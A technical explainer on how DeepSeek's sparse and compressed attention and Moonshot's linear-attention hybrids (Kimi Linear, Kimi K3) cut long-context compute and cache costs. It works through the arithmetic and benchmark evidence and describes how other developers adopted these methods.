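The sum runs over the indexer's heads. Each head j has its own short query qₜⱼ and weight wₜⱼ, both calculated from the current token, while all heads share one short key kₛ for the earlier token. ReLU replaces negative query-key products with zero. Suppose there are two heads, with weights 0.7 and 0.3. An earlier token whose products are 2 and −1 scores 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 = 1.4. One whose products are 1 and 3 scores 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6, so it ranks higher.

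DeepSeek first trains the indexer to imitate the main attention. It adds up the main attention's weights over all heads, rescales them to sum to one, and trains the indexer to produce the same distribution over earlier tokens. It then trains the whole model with attention restricted to the tokens the indexer selects, so that the model can adapt to using only part of the text.

The indexer takes little compute because it only has to rank tokens, which it can do with small heads and 8-bit numbers. In V3.2 it has 64 heads of 128 numbers each, so it does 8,192 multiplications for each earlier token in each layer. The main attention does 139,264, or 17 times as many. At V3.2's full window of 131,072 tokens, ranking all tokens and then attending to 2,048 of them takes about one-thirteenth as much arithmetic as attending to all of them.

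The factor cannot exceed 17, however long the input, because the indexer still has to score every earlier token. In prefill it cannot exceed five, because ordinary latent attention can use the unpacked keys and values there, which need less arithmetic. *ADIndex* (2026) notes that attention's work now grows in proportion to the length of the prompt, but the indexer's work in prefill still grows with the square of that length. *IndexCache* (2026) points out that every layer also repeats the indexer's search. At a million tokens, the indexer would account for about 90% of the arithmetic V3.2 does for a new token.

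Sparse attention makes the cache 22% larger. The cache still has to keep every earlier token, since any of them may become relevant later, and the indexer's key adds 128 numbers to the 576 already stored for each token. However, sparse attention reduces memory bandwidth use, because the model reads the short indexer key of every token but the full entries of only 2,048. If all numbers are stored at the same precision, this reduces cache reads by a factor of up to 4.5.

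The evidence that selection does little harm is fairly good for V3.2. DeepSeek made an experimental version by continuing to train V3.1-Terminus, then compared the two models after giving both the same post-training. They performed similarly on DeepSeek's benchmarks and received closely matched ratings from users of ChatbotArena, a site where people compare models' answers. On AA-LCR, an independent test of reasoning over long documents, the sparse model scored four points higher. However, these comparisons only cover inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. The 2,048 selected tokens are about 1.6% of the text at that length, but would be only 0.2% at a million tokens.

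### Merging tokens in DeepSeek-V4

*DeepSeek-V4* combines selection with compression along the sequence. Its layers alternate between two kinds of attention, which merge different numbers of tokens.

Compressed Sparse Attention stores one cache entry for every block of four tokens. The model first computes a list of 512 numbers for each token, then combines these lists in a weighted average, with separate weights for each of the 512 positions. It learns to set the weights according to the tokens' content and their place in the block. Each average covers eight tokens, four from the current block and four from the previous one, so neighbouring entries overlap and compression is less likely to damage a phrase that crosses a block boundary. The model builds a merged indexer key for each block in the same way. The indexer then uses the formula from V3.2 to score blocks instead of tokens, and the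 main attention uses only the highest-scoring blocks.

Heavily Compressed Attention merges each non-overlapping block of 128 tokens into one entry. This reduces a million tokens to about 7,800 entries, few enough for the model to attend to all of them without a selection step. Layers that use this method give the model a coarse view of the entire text, while the sparse layers give it a finer view of selected passages.

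| | Compressed Sparse Attention | Heavily Compressed Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per entry | 4 | 128 |
| Entries at one million tokens | 250,000 | about 7,800 |
| Entries each new token uses | 1,024 (V4-Pro), 512 (V4-Flash) | all |
| Layers in V4-Pro | 30 | 31 |
| Layers in V4-Flash | 21 | 20 |

Every layer also keeps the last 128 tokens uncompressed, which DeepSeek calls a sliding window. The team behind vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, explains that a token must not use text that comes after it, so it cannot use a block until the block is complete. Without the window, the first 127 tokens of a text would have nothing to attend to in the heavily compressed layers, and later tokens could not attend to the most recent words. The first two layers of V4-Flash use only the window.

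V4 also stores less in each entry. The same 512 numbers serve as both key and value for all heads, whereas a grouped-query layer with eight key-value heads would store 2,048. The position encoding rotates the keys, and because the values are the same numbers, it rotates them too. This would leave traces of absolute position in the output, so the model rotates the output back to remove them.

### The savings at a million tokens

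DeepSeek estimates that, with a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's compute per new token and 10% of its cache, while V4-Flash needs 10% and 7%. It also estimates that V4's cache is about 2% of the size required by a common design, grouped-query attention with eight key-value heads of 128 numbers each, stored in 16 bits. These are DeepSeek's own estimates of operations and bytes, so they don't measure how much faster the models run.

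Readers can check them against the published settings. The next table gives the compute, in billions of FLOP, for one new token after a million tokens of context. It counts all operations equally, regardless of precision. V3.2's context window is too short for such an input, so its column is hypothetical.

| | V3.2 | V4-Pro | V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 74 | 98 | 26 |
| Indexer | 999 | 123 | 86 |
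| Main attention | 35 | 74 | 23 |
| Total | 1,108 | 295 | 135 |
| Share of V3.2's total | 100% | 27% | 12% |

Nearly all of the saving comes from the indexer. In V4-Pro it has a quarter as many entries to score as in V3.2 and runs in only about half of the layers, so its work falls eightfold. The main attention does more work than in V3.2 because the heavily compressed layers attend to every entry. V4-Pro also has more active parameters (49 billion, up from 37 billion). Much of V4-Flash's advantage over V4-Pro comes from its smaller size.

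DeepSeek measures compute in 8-bit equivalents. If a 4-bit operation counts as half an 8-bit operation and a 16-bit operation counts as two, and the main attention runs in 16 bits, the same calculation gives exactly the published figures of 27% for V4-Pro and 10% for V4-Flash. Lower precision therefore explains almost none of V4-Pro's compute savings and a small part of V4-Flash's.

The compute saving also depends heavily on context length. At 8,000 tokens, V4-Pro uses 94% as much compute as V3.2 by this calculation, so a developer whose users send short prompts would gain little.

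Precision matters more for the cache. V4 stores most numbers in each entry in 8 bits each, the 64 that carry position in 16, and those in the indexer's keys in 4. To separate the effect of the design from that of precision, the vLLM team calculates the cache size as if every number took 16 bits. For a full window of 1,048,576 tokens, the cache would take 9.62 GiB for a V4 model with 61 layers and 83.9 GiB for V3.2. The design alone makes the cache 8.7 times smaller, and lower precision halves it again.

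DeepSeek's 10% is close to the vLLM team's 11.5% for the design alone, probably because V3.2 already stored most of its cache in 8 bits, so both sides of DeepSeek's comparison benefit from lower precision. But the baseline for the 2% figure uses 16 bits throughout. At equal precision, V4's cache would be about 4% of that baseline, so the design shrinks the cache 25-fold and lower precision halves it again.

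The table below extends the calculation to the other models at exactly one million tokens. The third column uses each model's actual storage format, and the last column shows how much of the cache the model reads to produce one token. The grouped-query row assumes 61 layers, as in V4-Pro.

| Model | Cache with all numbers in 16 bits | Cache as stored | Read per new token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped-query baseline | 250 GB | 250 GB | 250 GB |
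| V3 | 70 GB | 70 GB | 70 GB |
| V3.2 | 86 GB | 47 GB | 7.9 GB |
| V4-Pro | 9.8 GB | 4.9 GB | 0.64 GB |
| V4-Flash | 6.9 GB | 3.5 GB | 0.44 GB |
| V4.1-Flash | 3.2 GB | 0.89 GB | 0.18 GB |

An H100 takes about 21 milliseconds to read 70 GB and about 0.2 milliseconds to read 0.64 GB. With the smaller read, the cache no longer dominates decode time for a single user, and reading the model's weights matters more. For a provider serving many users, the size of the stored cache matters just as much.

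Because the model reads so little of the cache at each step, a provider can also keep most of it outside the GPU. *LeanSparse* (2026) does this with V4-Flash by moving the sparse layers' attention entries to the host computer's ordinary memory, which is cheaper and more plentiful, and fetching only the selected ones. The indexer's keys have to stay on the GPU because the model reads all of them for every token, but they make up only a tenth of the sparse layers' cache in V4-Flash's storage format.

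### Sharing the cache across layers in V4.1-Flash

Almost all of V4's remaining cache belongs to the sparse layers, each of which stores its own entries for the same text. V4.1-Flash removes most of this duplication. Only 4 of its 40 layers create cache entries for the full context. DeepSeek calls the new scheme Compressed Sparse Attention 2 and assigns each layer one of three modes:

- A layer in Full mode creates its own entries and indexer keys, and uses the indexer to select among them.
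- A layer in Reindex mode borrows the entries and keys of an earlier layer but makes its own selection.
- A layer in Reuse mode borrows both the entries and the selection, so it runs no indexer at all.

Every layer still calculates its own queries and keeps its own sliding window, and the first two layers again use only the window. Of the remaining 38 layers, 4 run in Full mode, 4 in Reindex mode and 30 in Reuse mode. DeepSeek drops Heavily Compressed Attention. It also merges fewer tokens, combining two per entry in the first half of the model and none in the second half. The model therefore stores the text in finer detail than V4 did, but stores fewer versions of it.

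These settings account exactly for the published cache size. In the first half of the model, three layers each store one entry for every two tokens, which makes 1.5 entries per token. One layer in the second half stores an entry for every token, for a total of 2.5. Each entry has 512 numbers of 4 bits, or 256 bytes, plus 32 bytes of scaling factors that restore the numbers' range. The indexer key takes another 68 bytes. The total is

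2.5 × (288 + 68) = 890 bytes per token

At one million tokens, V4.1-Flash's cache takes 0.89 GB. DeepSeek's first model, which used 437 times as much per token, would have needed about 389 GB. Lower precision contributes more to this reduction than it did in V4. With every number in 16 bits, V4.1-Flash would need 3,200 bytes per token, so the design accounts for a factor of about 122 of the 437-fold reduction and the smaller numbers for another 3.6. V4.1-Flash's cache is about a quarter the size of V4-Flash's, with the design contributing a factor of 2.1 and the switch to 4-bit storage about 1.8. DeepSeek trained the model to tolerate 4-bit entries and reports only a marginal loss of performance, but it kept the sliding window in 8 bits because it was more sensitive to lower precision.

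Sharing also reduces compute. Only eight layers run an indexer, and the four in Reindex mode don't have to search the whole text. The first layer of the model's second half scores every token and keeps the best 2,048 blocks of eight tokens. The later layers choose their 512 entries from those 16,384 candidates, so their work stays constant as the context grows. According to DeepSeek, lengthening the context from 4,000 tokens to a million raises the compute per new token by only a quarter. That figure counts a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one. If all operations counted equally, the increase would still be only about 60%.

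The last major change reduces the computation needed for prefill, the stage in which the model reads its input. Software agents mostly read, because every file they open and every tool result becomes new input, while their own output is comparatively short. DeepSeek therefore split the model into a 20-layer encoder and a 20-layer decoder. Because the decoder's cache entries come directly from the encoder's final hidden states, the model can read a prompt by running nearly all of its tokens through the encoder only, which uses 8 billion active parameters per token. Each token it generates goes through both halves, which uses 16 billion.

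For V4-Flash, the figure is 13 billion in both phases. Excluding attention, V4.1-Flash therefore needs 38% less compute than V4-Flash to read a token but 23% more to write one. This favours agents over applications that turn a short prompt into a long answer. V4.1-Flash is also much larger, with 552 billion parameters compared with 284 billion, plus a 196-billion-parameter lookup table from which it retrieves a few entries per token. A host therefore needs more memory to load V4.1-Flash than V4-Flash, although each request takes less.

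The sliding window complicates the split, because the decoder calculates its window entries from its own hidden states. An entry in one layer depends on the 128 tokens before it in the layer below, and those depend on still earlier tokens, so calculating the entries exactly would require running the last 20 × 128 = 2,560 tokens of the prompt through the decoder. After a 300-token tool result, this would take more computation than reading the result. DeepSeek instead runs only the last 128 tokens through the decoder, which makes the entries approximate.

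V4.1-Flash uses the same approximation in the encoder to save disk space. Providers store the caches of past conversations so they don't have to reprocess the text when a user returns. In V4, window entries took up almost half of this stored cache. V4.1-Flash keeps them for only a few minutes and recalculates them approximately if the user comes back later. Together with the smaller main cache, this reduces long-term storage to about an eighth of V4-Flash's. DeepSeek reports a negligible effect on answer quality, though the results are no longer identical to those of an exact calculation.

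### What the model can lose

Each of these steps discards information the model may need later. The latent vector forces the keys and values of all heads to be functions of the same 512 numbers. The model learns under this constraint from the start of training, which probably explains why DeepSeek finds performance comparable to ordinary attention. Merging tokens compresses the context more severely. In a heavily compressed layer, 128 tokens, or nearly a hundred words, become one weighted average, a vector of 512 numbers. Many different passages can produce nearly the same average, so such a layer can preserve the fact that a page discusses an invoice but lose the invoice number. To recover the number, the model relies on a sparse layer selecting the right block.

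Selection fails in a different way, because a block outside the top 1,024 contributes nothing to that layer of V4-Pro. At a million tokens, the selected blocks represent about 4,100 tokens, or 0.4% of the text. That should be enough to find one clause in a contract, but it may not be enough to count every mention of a person in a long archive, where there can be more relevant passages than the layer can select. On a test that asks for specific items from a long conversation, V4-Pro's accuracy falls from above 0.82 at up to 256,000 tokens to 0.59 at a million, according to an account of *DeepSeek-V4* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. But models with other kinds of attention also get worse on longer inputs, so the decline alone does not show that selection is the cause.

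Even a perfect imitation of attention weights can select the wrong tokens. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Is Matrix Approximation, Not Choosing from a Bag of Values*, show this with a small example. One token has a weight of 0.99 and the value (0, 0.1), and another has a weight of 0.01 and the value (100, 200). Full attention gives about (1, 2.1). Keeping only the heavily weighted token gives (0, 0.1), which misses nearly everything, while keeping the other gives (1, 2). They propose to rank tokens by how much each one reduces the error in the output,

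2a(o · v) − a²|v|²

where a is the token's weight, v its value and o the output of full attention. The lightly weighted token scores 5.4 by this measure and the other 0.4.

In Wan and colleagues' experiments, the new ranking improved three existing sparse methods, but they did not test it on DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's indexer learns to imitate attention weights, so it could make the same kind of mistake. V4 offers some protection because it rescales all entries to a similar length before using them as values, so one value can hardly be a thousand times larger than another, as one was in the example. V3.2 and V4 also train with selection in place, so the main model can learn to give high weights to the tokens it needs. The three methods that Wan and colleagues improved were designed to approximate the attention of a model trained without selection.

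*Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) reports direct tests of how sharing selections between layers affects V3.2, at ratios from 1/2 to 1/32. The ratio is presumably the proportion of layers that still run their own indexer. The table gives the change in score on two long-input tests, RULER and LongBench v2. An asterisk marks changes too large for the reported margin of error to explain.

| Ratio | RULER | LongBench v2 | LongBench v2, with extra training by distillation |
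|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | −0.9 | −1.6 | −0.8 |
| 1/8 | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| 1/16 | −1.4 | −5.6* | −2.4 |
| 1/32 | −8.6* | −29.8* | −5.2* |

The losses are mostly small down to a ratio of 1/8 and then grow quickly, although extra training recovers most of the loss on LongBench v2. However, V3.2 lost a significant 2.7 points on RULER at a ratio of 1/2. In V4.1-Flash, 8 of 38 layers run an indexer, or about 1 in 5, which is within the range where V3.2's losses were mostly small. V4.1-Flash shares entries as well as selections, which V3.2 did not do in these tests, but it could adapt to this throughout pre-training.

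## How do linear-attention hybrids make long contexts cheaper, and what do they lose?

DeepSeek's designs shrink the cache, but it still grows with the length of the input. Linear attention replaces the cache with a fixed-size memory. This memory can't keep every detail, so developers usually build hybrids, which combine linear layers with some layers of ordinary full attention, which keeps an entry for every token. Two of the best-documented hybrids come from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which tested the design in a fairly small model, Kimi Linear, in October 2025 and used it in a very large one, Kimi K3, in July 2026.

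### A memory of fixed size

The softmax step in full attention makes each token's weight depend on the scores of all the others. Linear attention leaves it out and uses the product of query and key directly as the weight. The output for token t is then the sum of (qₜ · kᵢ)vᵢ over all tokens i so far. Since every term contains the same query, the model can combine the keys and values before it knows what the query will be. It adds them up in a matrix S, called the state:

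Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ,  oₜ = Sₜᵀqₜ

The product kₜvₜᵀ is a table of every number in the key multiplied by every number in the value. If the key and value each have 128 numbers, the state has 16,384 entries per head, and the model can discard the keys and values.

For the state to return a stored value exactly, that value's key must be at right angles to all the other keys. Only 128 such keys fit in 128 dimensions. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, from the newsletter codepointer, explains that when a text has more keys than that, some must overlap, and each lookup returns a mixture of values.

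Reusing a key causes a similar problem. Suppose a program sets a variable to 5 and later to 8, and the model stores both values under the same key of length 1. The basic recurrence adds them, so a query for the variable returns 13. The delta rule avoids this by looking up what the state already returns for the key and storing only the difference:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁ᵀkₜ)ᵀ

The model calculates the write strength βₜ, a number between 0 and 1, from the current token. In the example, the lookup returns 5, so at full strength the model adds 3, and later queries return 8.

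The delta rule removes old information only when a similar key comes up again. Gating makes the rest fade. Gated DeltaNet, an earlier design, multiplies the whole state in each head by one number between 0 and 1 at every token. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), Moonshot's version, uses a separate number for each of the 128 rows of the state. A row that keeps 99% of its contents at each token loses half of them in 69 tokens, while a row that keeps 99.99% takes about 6,900. The model recalculates these numbers at every token, so it can also clear out old material when the topic changes.

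Each linear-attention head does about 65,000 multiplications per token to fade, correct, write and read its state, regardless of the input's length. A full-attention head of the same size does 256 for each earlier token, so linear attention needs less arithmetic once the text is longer than about 256 tokens. In prefill and training, updating the state token by token would leave much of a GPU idle, so Moonshot's software processes blocks of 16 tokens with larger matrix multiplications and updates the state once per block. For a million tokens, this cuts the number of sequential updates from a million to 62,500 without changing the result.

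### What a fixed memory can recall

No training method can make a fixed-size memory recall unlimited detail. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives this limit from information theory. A state of d numbers with p bits each holds at most d × p bits, so a model reading a text with N independent facts of b bits each must lose some of them once N × b exceeds d × p.

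In practice, stored items interfere with one another long before the state runs out of bits. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, measured this with a synthetic task in which a model reads random key-value pairs and must then give the right value when a key reappears. Simple linear attention and DeltaNet, which adds the delta rule, recalled about one pair for every 32 numbers in the state, and each pair carried only 24 bits of information. Increasing the number of parameters from 0.27 million to 4.4 million made little difference if the state stayed the same size, so developers can't expect a bigger model to remember more unless its state also grows.

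This is still a lot of memory at the size of a real language model. Based on the measured ratio, a single layer with a state of about 130,000 numbers should recall roughly 3,600 pairs. When Lindqvist and Orvieto trained such a layer on 4,096 pairs in a 16,000-token input, DeltaNet recalled 3,442 of them and simple linear attention 3,018.

Language models with linear attention make poor use of this capacity. The same researchers trained five models of about 340 million parameters on 15 billion tokens, four with different kinds of linear attention and one with full attention. All five predicted most tokens about equally well. The linear models did worse than the full-attention model when they could predict a word by recalling a rare pair of words from earlier in the text, especially if the pair was at least 512 tokens back. In that case, even KDA, the best of the four, had a loss 0.33 higher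 than full attention, meaning it gave the right token roughly 28% less probability.

Ordinary question-answering tests can hide this weakness. Lindqvist and Orvieto replaced the answer in a supporting document with a different one and counted how often the models gave the replacement. When they asked the original question, the full-attention model did so 16.4% of the time and the KDA model 14.4%. When they prompted the models with the four words just before the replacement in the document, the rates rose to 73.8% and 60.3%, widening the gap from 2 points to 13.5.

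Part of the problem seems to come from training. Only 1.7% of token predictions in the training text depend on recalling a rare pair, so the models get little practice at it. In the last fifth of training, Lindqvist and Orvieto repeated sentences within the text and gave extra weight to predictions that benefit from a longer context. Together, these changes closed the long-distance gap without enlarging the state or adding training, though general language modelling got slightly worse. However, the full-attention model in that comparison had only standard training, and it might also have improved with the same changes.

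### How much full attention to keep

Even one layer of full attention can restore exact recall. In a small test by Chen and colleagues, a model with a state of 64 numbers got 99.4% of exact retrievals wrong. After they added a full-attention layer, it made no errors. The added layer also uses more memory, since its cache grows with the input, so the comparison is not at equal memory. Still, it shows why developers don't need full attention in every layer, because once a few layers can look up any earlier token, the others can work with a summary.

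*A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) recommends three to six linear-attention layers per full-attention layer to match the recall of an ordinary transformer. Moonshot tested a wider range of ratios in small 16-layer models. The table shows the models' perplexity on held-out text, a measure of prediction error (lower is better), and the share of layers that still need a growing cache.

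| Linear layers per full layer | Perplexity | Layers with a growing cache |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (full attention only) | 5.77 | 100% |
| 1 | 5.66 | 50% |
| 3 | 5.65 | 25% |
| 7 | 5.70 | 12.5% |
| 15 | 5.82 | 6.25% |

Moonshot chose a ratio of three linear-attention layers to one full-attention layer. Compared with a one-to-one ratio, this halves the cache, and the difference in quality is probably too small to matter. The models in this test trained on sequences of only 4,096 tokens, so their perplexities are weak evidence about recall over much longer distances.

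Other developers have adopted the ratio. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model with three KDA layers per full-attention layer. It reports that replacing Gated DeltaNet with KDA raised mathematics scores by two to six points in tests at 5 to 15 billion parameters. This result supports Moonshot's choice of linear layer, but not its claim that a hybrid beats full attention.

Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models are also hybrids, but they use Mamba layers, a related design with a fixed-size state. Mamba-2 lets old information fade but has no delta rule. In Moonshot's tests of tiny two-layer models, Mamba-2 failed at reversing a sequence, recalling paired items and tracking stacks of items. Those models had no full-attention layers, so the result is stronger evidence about the Mamba-2 layer than about hybrids that use it.

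### The comparison behind Kimi Linear

*Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) claims that its hybrid is the first to outperform full attention in fair comparisons. It also claims up to 75% less cache and up to six times the decoding throughput with a million tokens of context. The 75% follows from the design, because three of every four layers have no growing cache.

The claim about quality is more surprising and has better evidence than most. Moonshot trained several models with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, on the same 1.4 trillion tokens with the same recipe. One used multi-head latent attention, DeepSeek's compressed form of full attention, in every layer. The others were hybrids with three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer. All the models trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens before a separate stage extended their context.

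On MMLU-Pro, which has short inputs, Kimi Linear scored 51.0 after pre-training, compared with 47.2 for full attention. The table shows some of the long-context results, all at 128,000 tokens. MRCR tests whether a model can retrieve specific items from a long conversation, and RepoQA tests whether it can find a piece of code in a large codebase. The average also includes three scores not shown in the table.

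| Model | RULER | MRCR | LongBench v2 | Frames | RepoQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 81.3 | 22.6 | 36.1 | 60.5 | 63.0 | 52.2 |
| Hybrid with Gated DeltaNet | 80.5 | 23.9 | 32.6 | 58.7 | 63.0 | 51.2 |
| Hybrid with KDA and rotary position encoding | 78.8 | 22.0 | 35.4 | 59.9 | 66.5 | 51.8 |
| Kimi Linear | 84.3 | 29.6 | 35.0 | 58.8 | 68.5 | 54.5 |

Kimi Linear has the highest average, and its largest gain is on MRCR, where one might expect a fixed-size memory to do badly. Full attention scores higher on LongBench v2 and Frames, which test reasoning over long documents, although the abstract of *Kimi Linear* suggests that the model wins everywhere.

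The two other hybrids both score slightly lower on average than full attention, so the advantage depends on details of the design. One of them differs from Kimi Linear only by adding rotary position encoding to the full-attention layers. Kimi Linear uses no position encoding in those layers because the fading state in its linear layers already encodes which tokens are recent. Adding it lowers the average score by 2.7 points, which removes the advantage. Moonshot suggests that the encoding makes these layers focus too much on nearby tokens.

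With identical settings, the hybrid also learned faster than full attention in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. This is encouraging for developers because more efficient attention saves the most training time on long attempts. But mathematics problems don't test the hybrid's most likely weakness, which is recalling details from a very long input.

These runs were also small. Training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, so each comparison run used about 2.5 × 10²² FLOP, around 1/400 of Epoch AI's estimate of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training compute. The results show that a hybrid can match full attention at a size many developers could afford to test, but they can't rule out a weakness that appears only in larger models.

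The hybrid processed prompts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens about as fast as full attention, but it was 2.3 times as fast at 512,000 tokens and 2.9 times as fast at a million. Removing three quarters of the attention work can speed up processing at most fourfold. By the formula from the discussion of theory, 1/(1 − s + s/4), where s is attention's share of the full-attention model's prefill time, these speedups imply that s was about 75% at 512,000 tokens and 87% at a million.

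The sixfold gain in decoding is above this ceiling because it comes from larger batches as well as smaller reads. A smaller cache leaves room for those larger batches, so a provider with many long requests can get close to the advertised figure, but someone running the model for a single user can't.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi team (2026) announced K3 as the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The model card lists 104 billion active parameters and a context window of 1,048,576 tokens. Of K3's 93 layers, 69 are linear layers using KDA and 24 are full-attention layers using latent attention, with a gate that can reduce each head's output. The layers repeat a pattern of three linear and one full 23 times, then end with one more full layer. The technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), confirms the context window and parameter count and describes reinforcement learning on agent tasks with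 a million tokens of context.

codepointer works out the size of the cache from the published settings. Each full layer stores 576 numbers per token, as in DeepSeek-V3, so 24 layers take 27,648 bytes per token with 16-bit numbers. With full attention in all 93 layers, the cache would take 107,136 bytes, or 3.9 times as much. The linear layers add a fixed 222 MiB per request, which means that for inputs shorter than about 2,900 tokens, the hybrid needs more memory than full attention would.

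The next table extends the calculation to a million tokens and compares K3 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In the last column, we assume that K3's full layers use the same shortcut for latent attention as DeepSeek's.

| Model | Cache with 16-bit numbers | Attention compute per new token |
|---|---|---|
| K3 with full attention in all layers | 107 GB | 19 trillion FLOP |
| K3 | 28 GB | 5 trillion FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.8 GB | 0.2 trillion FLOP |

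By this count, the hybrid saves much less than DeepSeek's combination of merging and selection. K3's 24 full layers still keep an entry for every token and attend to all of them, so the total can't fall by more than a factor of 3.9, however little the other layers add. In return, K3 can look up any single token exactly, without an indexer that might miss it. The approaches seem compatible, and a developer could use sparse attention in a hybrid's full layers.

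It is harder to estimate how much K3's linear layers can remember. Their combined state holds about a hundred times more bits than a million tokens of text, so that much text is far below the theoretical limit. But Lindqvist and Orvieto, testing with a larger vocabulary, measured a recall capacity of one pair per 36 numbers in the state. If that ratio also held for K3, each linear layer could recall about 44,000 pairs, and a million-token archive can easily contain more details than that. K3's 69 linear layers may store different things, but K3 probably depends on its full-attention layers for exact quotations and rare names.

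### Reasons for caution

Some developers, including MiniMax, another Chinese company, have used linear attention in one model and then returned to full attention, as MiniMax did for M2. A developer might do this because a flaw in a new kind of attention may show up only at a large scale, where it is expensive to find, and because the software for linear attention is less mature. K3 weakens the first reason, because Moonshot kept the design when it went from 48 billion parameters to 2.8 trillion. But no one has published a full-attention model of K3's size with the same training, so it's impossible to tell whether K3 would have been better without the linear layers.

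The software problem is easier to see. With full attention, a server that reuses the cache of a shared opening text can keep the entries up to the point where two requests diverge. A linear layer has only a running total, which can't be wound back, so the server must save copies of the state along the way. For K3, each copy takes as much memory as the growing cache does for about 8,400 tokens. Moonshot acknowledges that KDA poses new challenges for this kind of reuse, and it wrote an implementation for vLLM. On the company's own service, more than 90% of the input for coding work is already in the cache, so the difficulty can be overcome. Other hosts now get the software from Moonshot, but the first developer to use such a design has to write it.

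There is also doubt about how well K3 uses its window. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) object that Moonshot supports its claim with benchmark scores but no measurements of the mechanism that is supposed to produce them. They focus on two known problems. Language models recall facts better from some parts of a text than from others, and they form attention sinks, in which heads with nothing useful to attend to put their weight on the first token. In a 15-billion-parameter model from earlier research, the first token received 46.7% of all attention, and a gate like the one in K3 reduced this to 4.8%. That study stopped at 128,000 tokens, an eighth of K3's window, and nobody has published the same measurements for K3.

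The criticism is fair, but it concerns missing evidence rather than a demonstrated fault. A high score shows that a model can do the benchmark's task, whatever its heads attend to, but not that it would find a fact equally well anywhere in a million tokens. In Moonshot's own tests on BrowseComp, which involves searching the web for information that is hard to find, K3 scored 90.4 with the full window and 91.2 when the software condensed its history after 300,000 tokens. The score with the full window was slightly lower, so keeping the whole history brought no visible benefit.

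Rizwan and colleagues tested four models with only about a million parameters each. Gating did not remove the sink at that size, although it does in larger models, so their results can't be used to predict how K3 behaves. The sink and the unevenness of recall changed independently, which suggests that fixing one may not fix the other. Moonshot has released K3's weights, so anyone with enough hardware can measure its recall at different positions using the procedure that Rizwan and colleagues published, which includes pass marks set in advance.

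## How easily can another developer adopt these methods?

Other developers have built most of these designs into their own models within about five to fourteen months of publication. Copying the attention design is the easier part. An adopter also has to make it work with its own training recipe, and needs data and reinforcement-learning systems that the papers describe but don't supply.

The table lists five methods, each with an early, well-documented adopter. Smaller models may have used some of them sooner.

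| Method | First published | Adopter | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent attention | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI), July 2025 | 14 |
| Upper layers reuse a cache built by lower layers | YOCO, May 2024 | Gemma 3n (Google), mid-2025, in a related form | about 12 |
| Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) | Kimi Linear, October 2025 | Solar Open 2 (Upstage), July 2026 | 9 |
| DeepSeek Sparse Attention | V3.2-Exp, September 2025 | GLM-5 (Z.ai), February 2026 | 5 |
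| Learned merging of tokens | DeepSeek-V4, April 2026 | Kwai Summary Attention V2 (Kuaishou), 2026 | at most 8 |

These intervals include the adopting model's training time, so the decision to adopt came earlier. Sparse attention may have spread fastest because the Chinese company Z.ai could add it near the end of a training run, while Upstage, a Korean company, needed KDA in place from the start. Nine months may also overstate the delay for KDA, because AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base adopted it in 2026 too.

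### What the adopters changed

Z.ai had trouble with latent attention before it turned to sparse attention. According to *GLM-5* (2026), latent attention scored lower than grouped-query attention in the company's tests, with 48.9 against 53.3 on the reasoning test BBH and 33.5 against 38.5 on the programming test HumanEval. The cause seems to have been an interaction with the optimizer, Muon, which turns training errors into parameter updates. Muon rebalances each matrix of updates as a whole, and Z.ai had been treating the matrices of all heads as one. After Z.ai split them by head, the scores rose to 51.8 and 36.7. Z.ai says this matches grouped-query attention, although both scores are still slightly lower.

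Z.ai also changed the number of attention heads. DeepSeek had chosen 128 to suit Nvidia's H800, but Z.ai considered this number wrong for other hardware. It used a third fewer heads and made each one larger, which kept training compute constant but reduced computation during decoding. With the 64 heads of the later GLM-5.1, latent attention does about 121 FLOP per byte of cache, half as many as in DeepSeek-V3. GLM-5.2 departs further from DeepSeek's design by sharing one indexer among every four sparse layers, according to *Multi-layer Indexer*.

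Upstage kept Kimi Linear's ratio of three linear-attention layers to one full-attention layer in Solar Open 2, a model with 250 billion parameters, 15 billion of them active. According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), Upstage changed the full-attention layers to use grouped-query attention instead of latent attention, added a gate to their output, and placed them first in each group of four.

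Upstage's most interesting change is to the delta rule, which updates the linear layers' memory. A write at strength β leaves a fraction 1 − β of the old value under the key. In Kimi Linear, β lies between 0 and 1, so the old value can only shrink or disappear. Upstage allows β up to 2. When β is 2, writing a zero turns a stored 5 into −5, and writing another zero turns it back into 5. The model can use this to track whether something has happened an odd or even number of times, which is impossible if stored values can only shrink.

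Upstage tested the changes on a model with 10 billion parameters. Linear layers without position encoding reached a given loss with 82.6% of the baseline's training tokens, and the other three changes saved roughly 3%, 1.5% and 1%. All four changes together would save about 22%. Upstage also reports a much larger saving on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where the new design reached 55% after 210 billion tokens and the old one after 671 billion. The loss figures are probably the better guide, because a small improvement in loss can let a small model reach a particular test score much earlier. Neither comparison measures recall over long distances.

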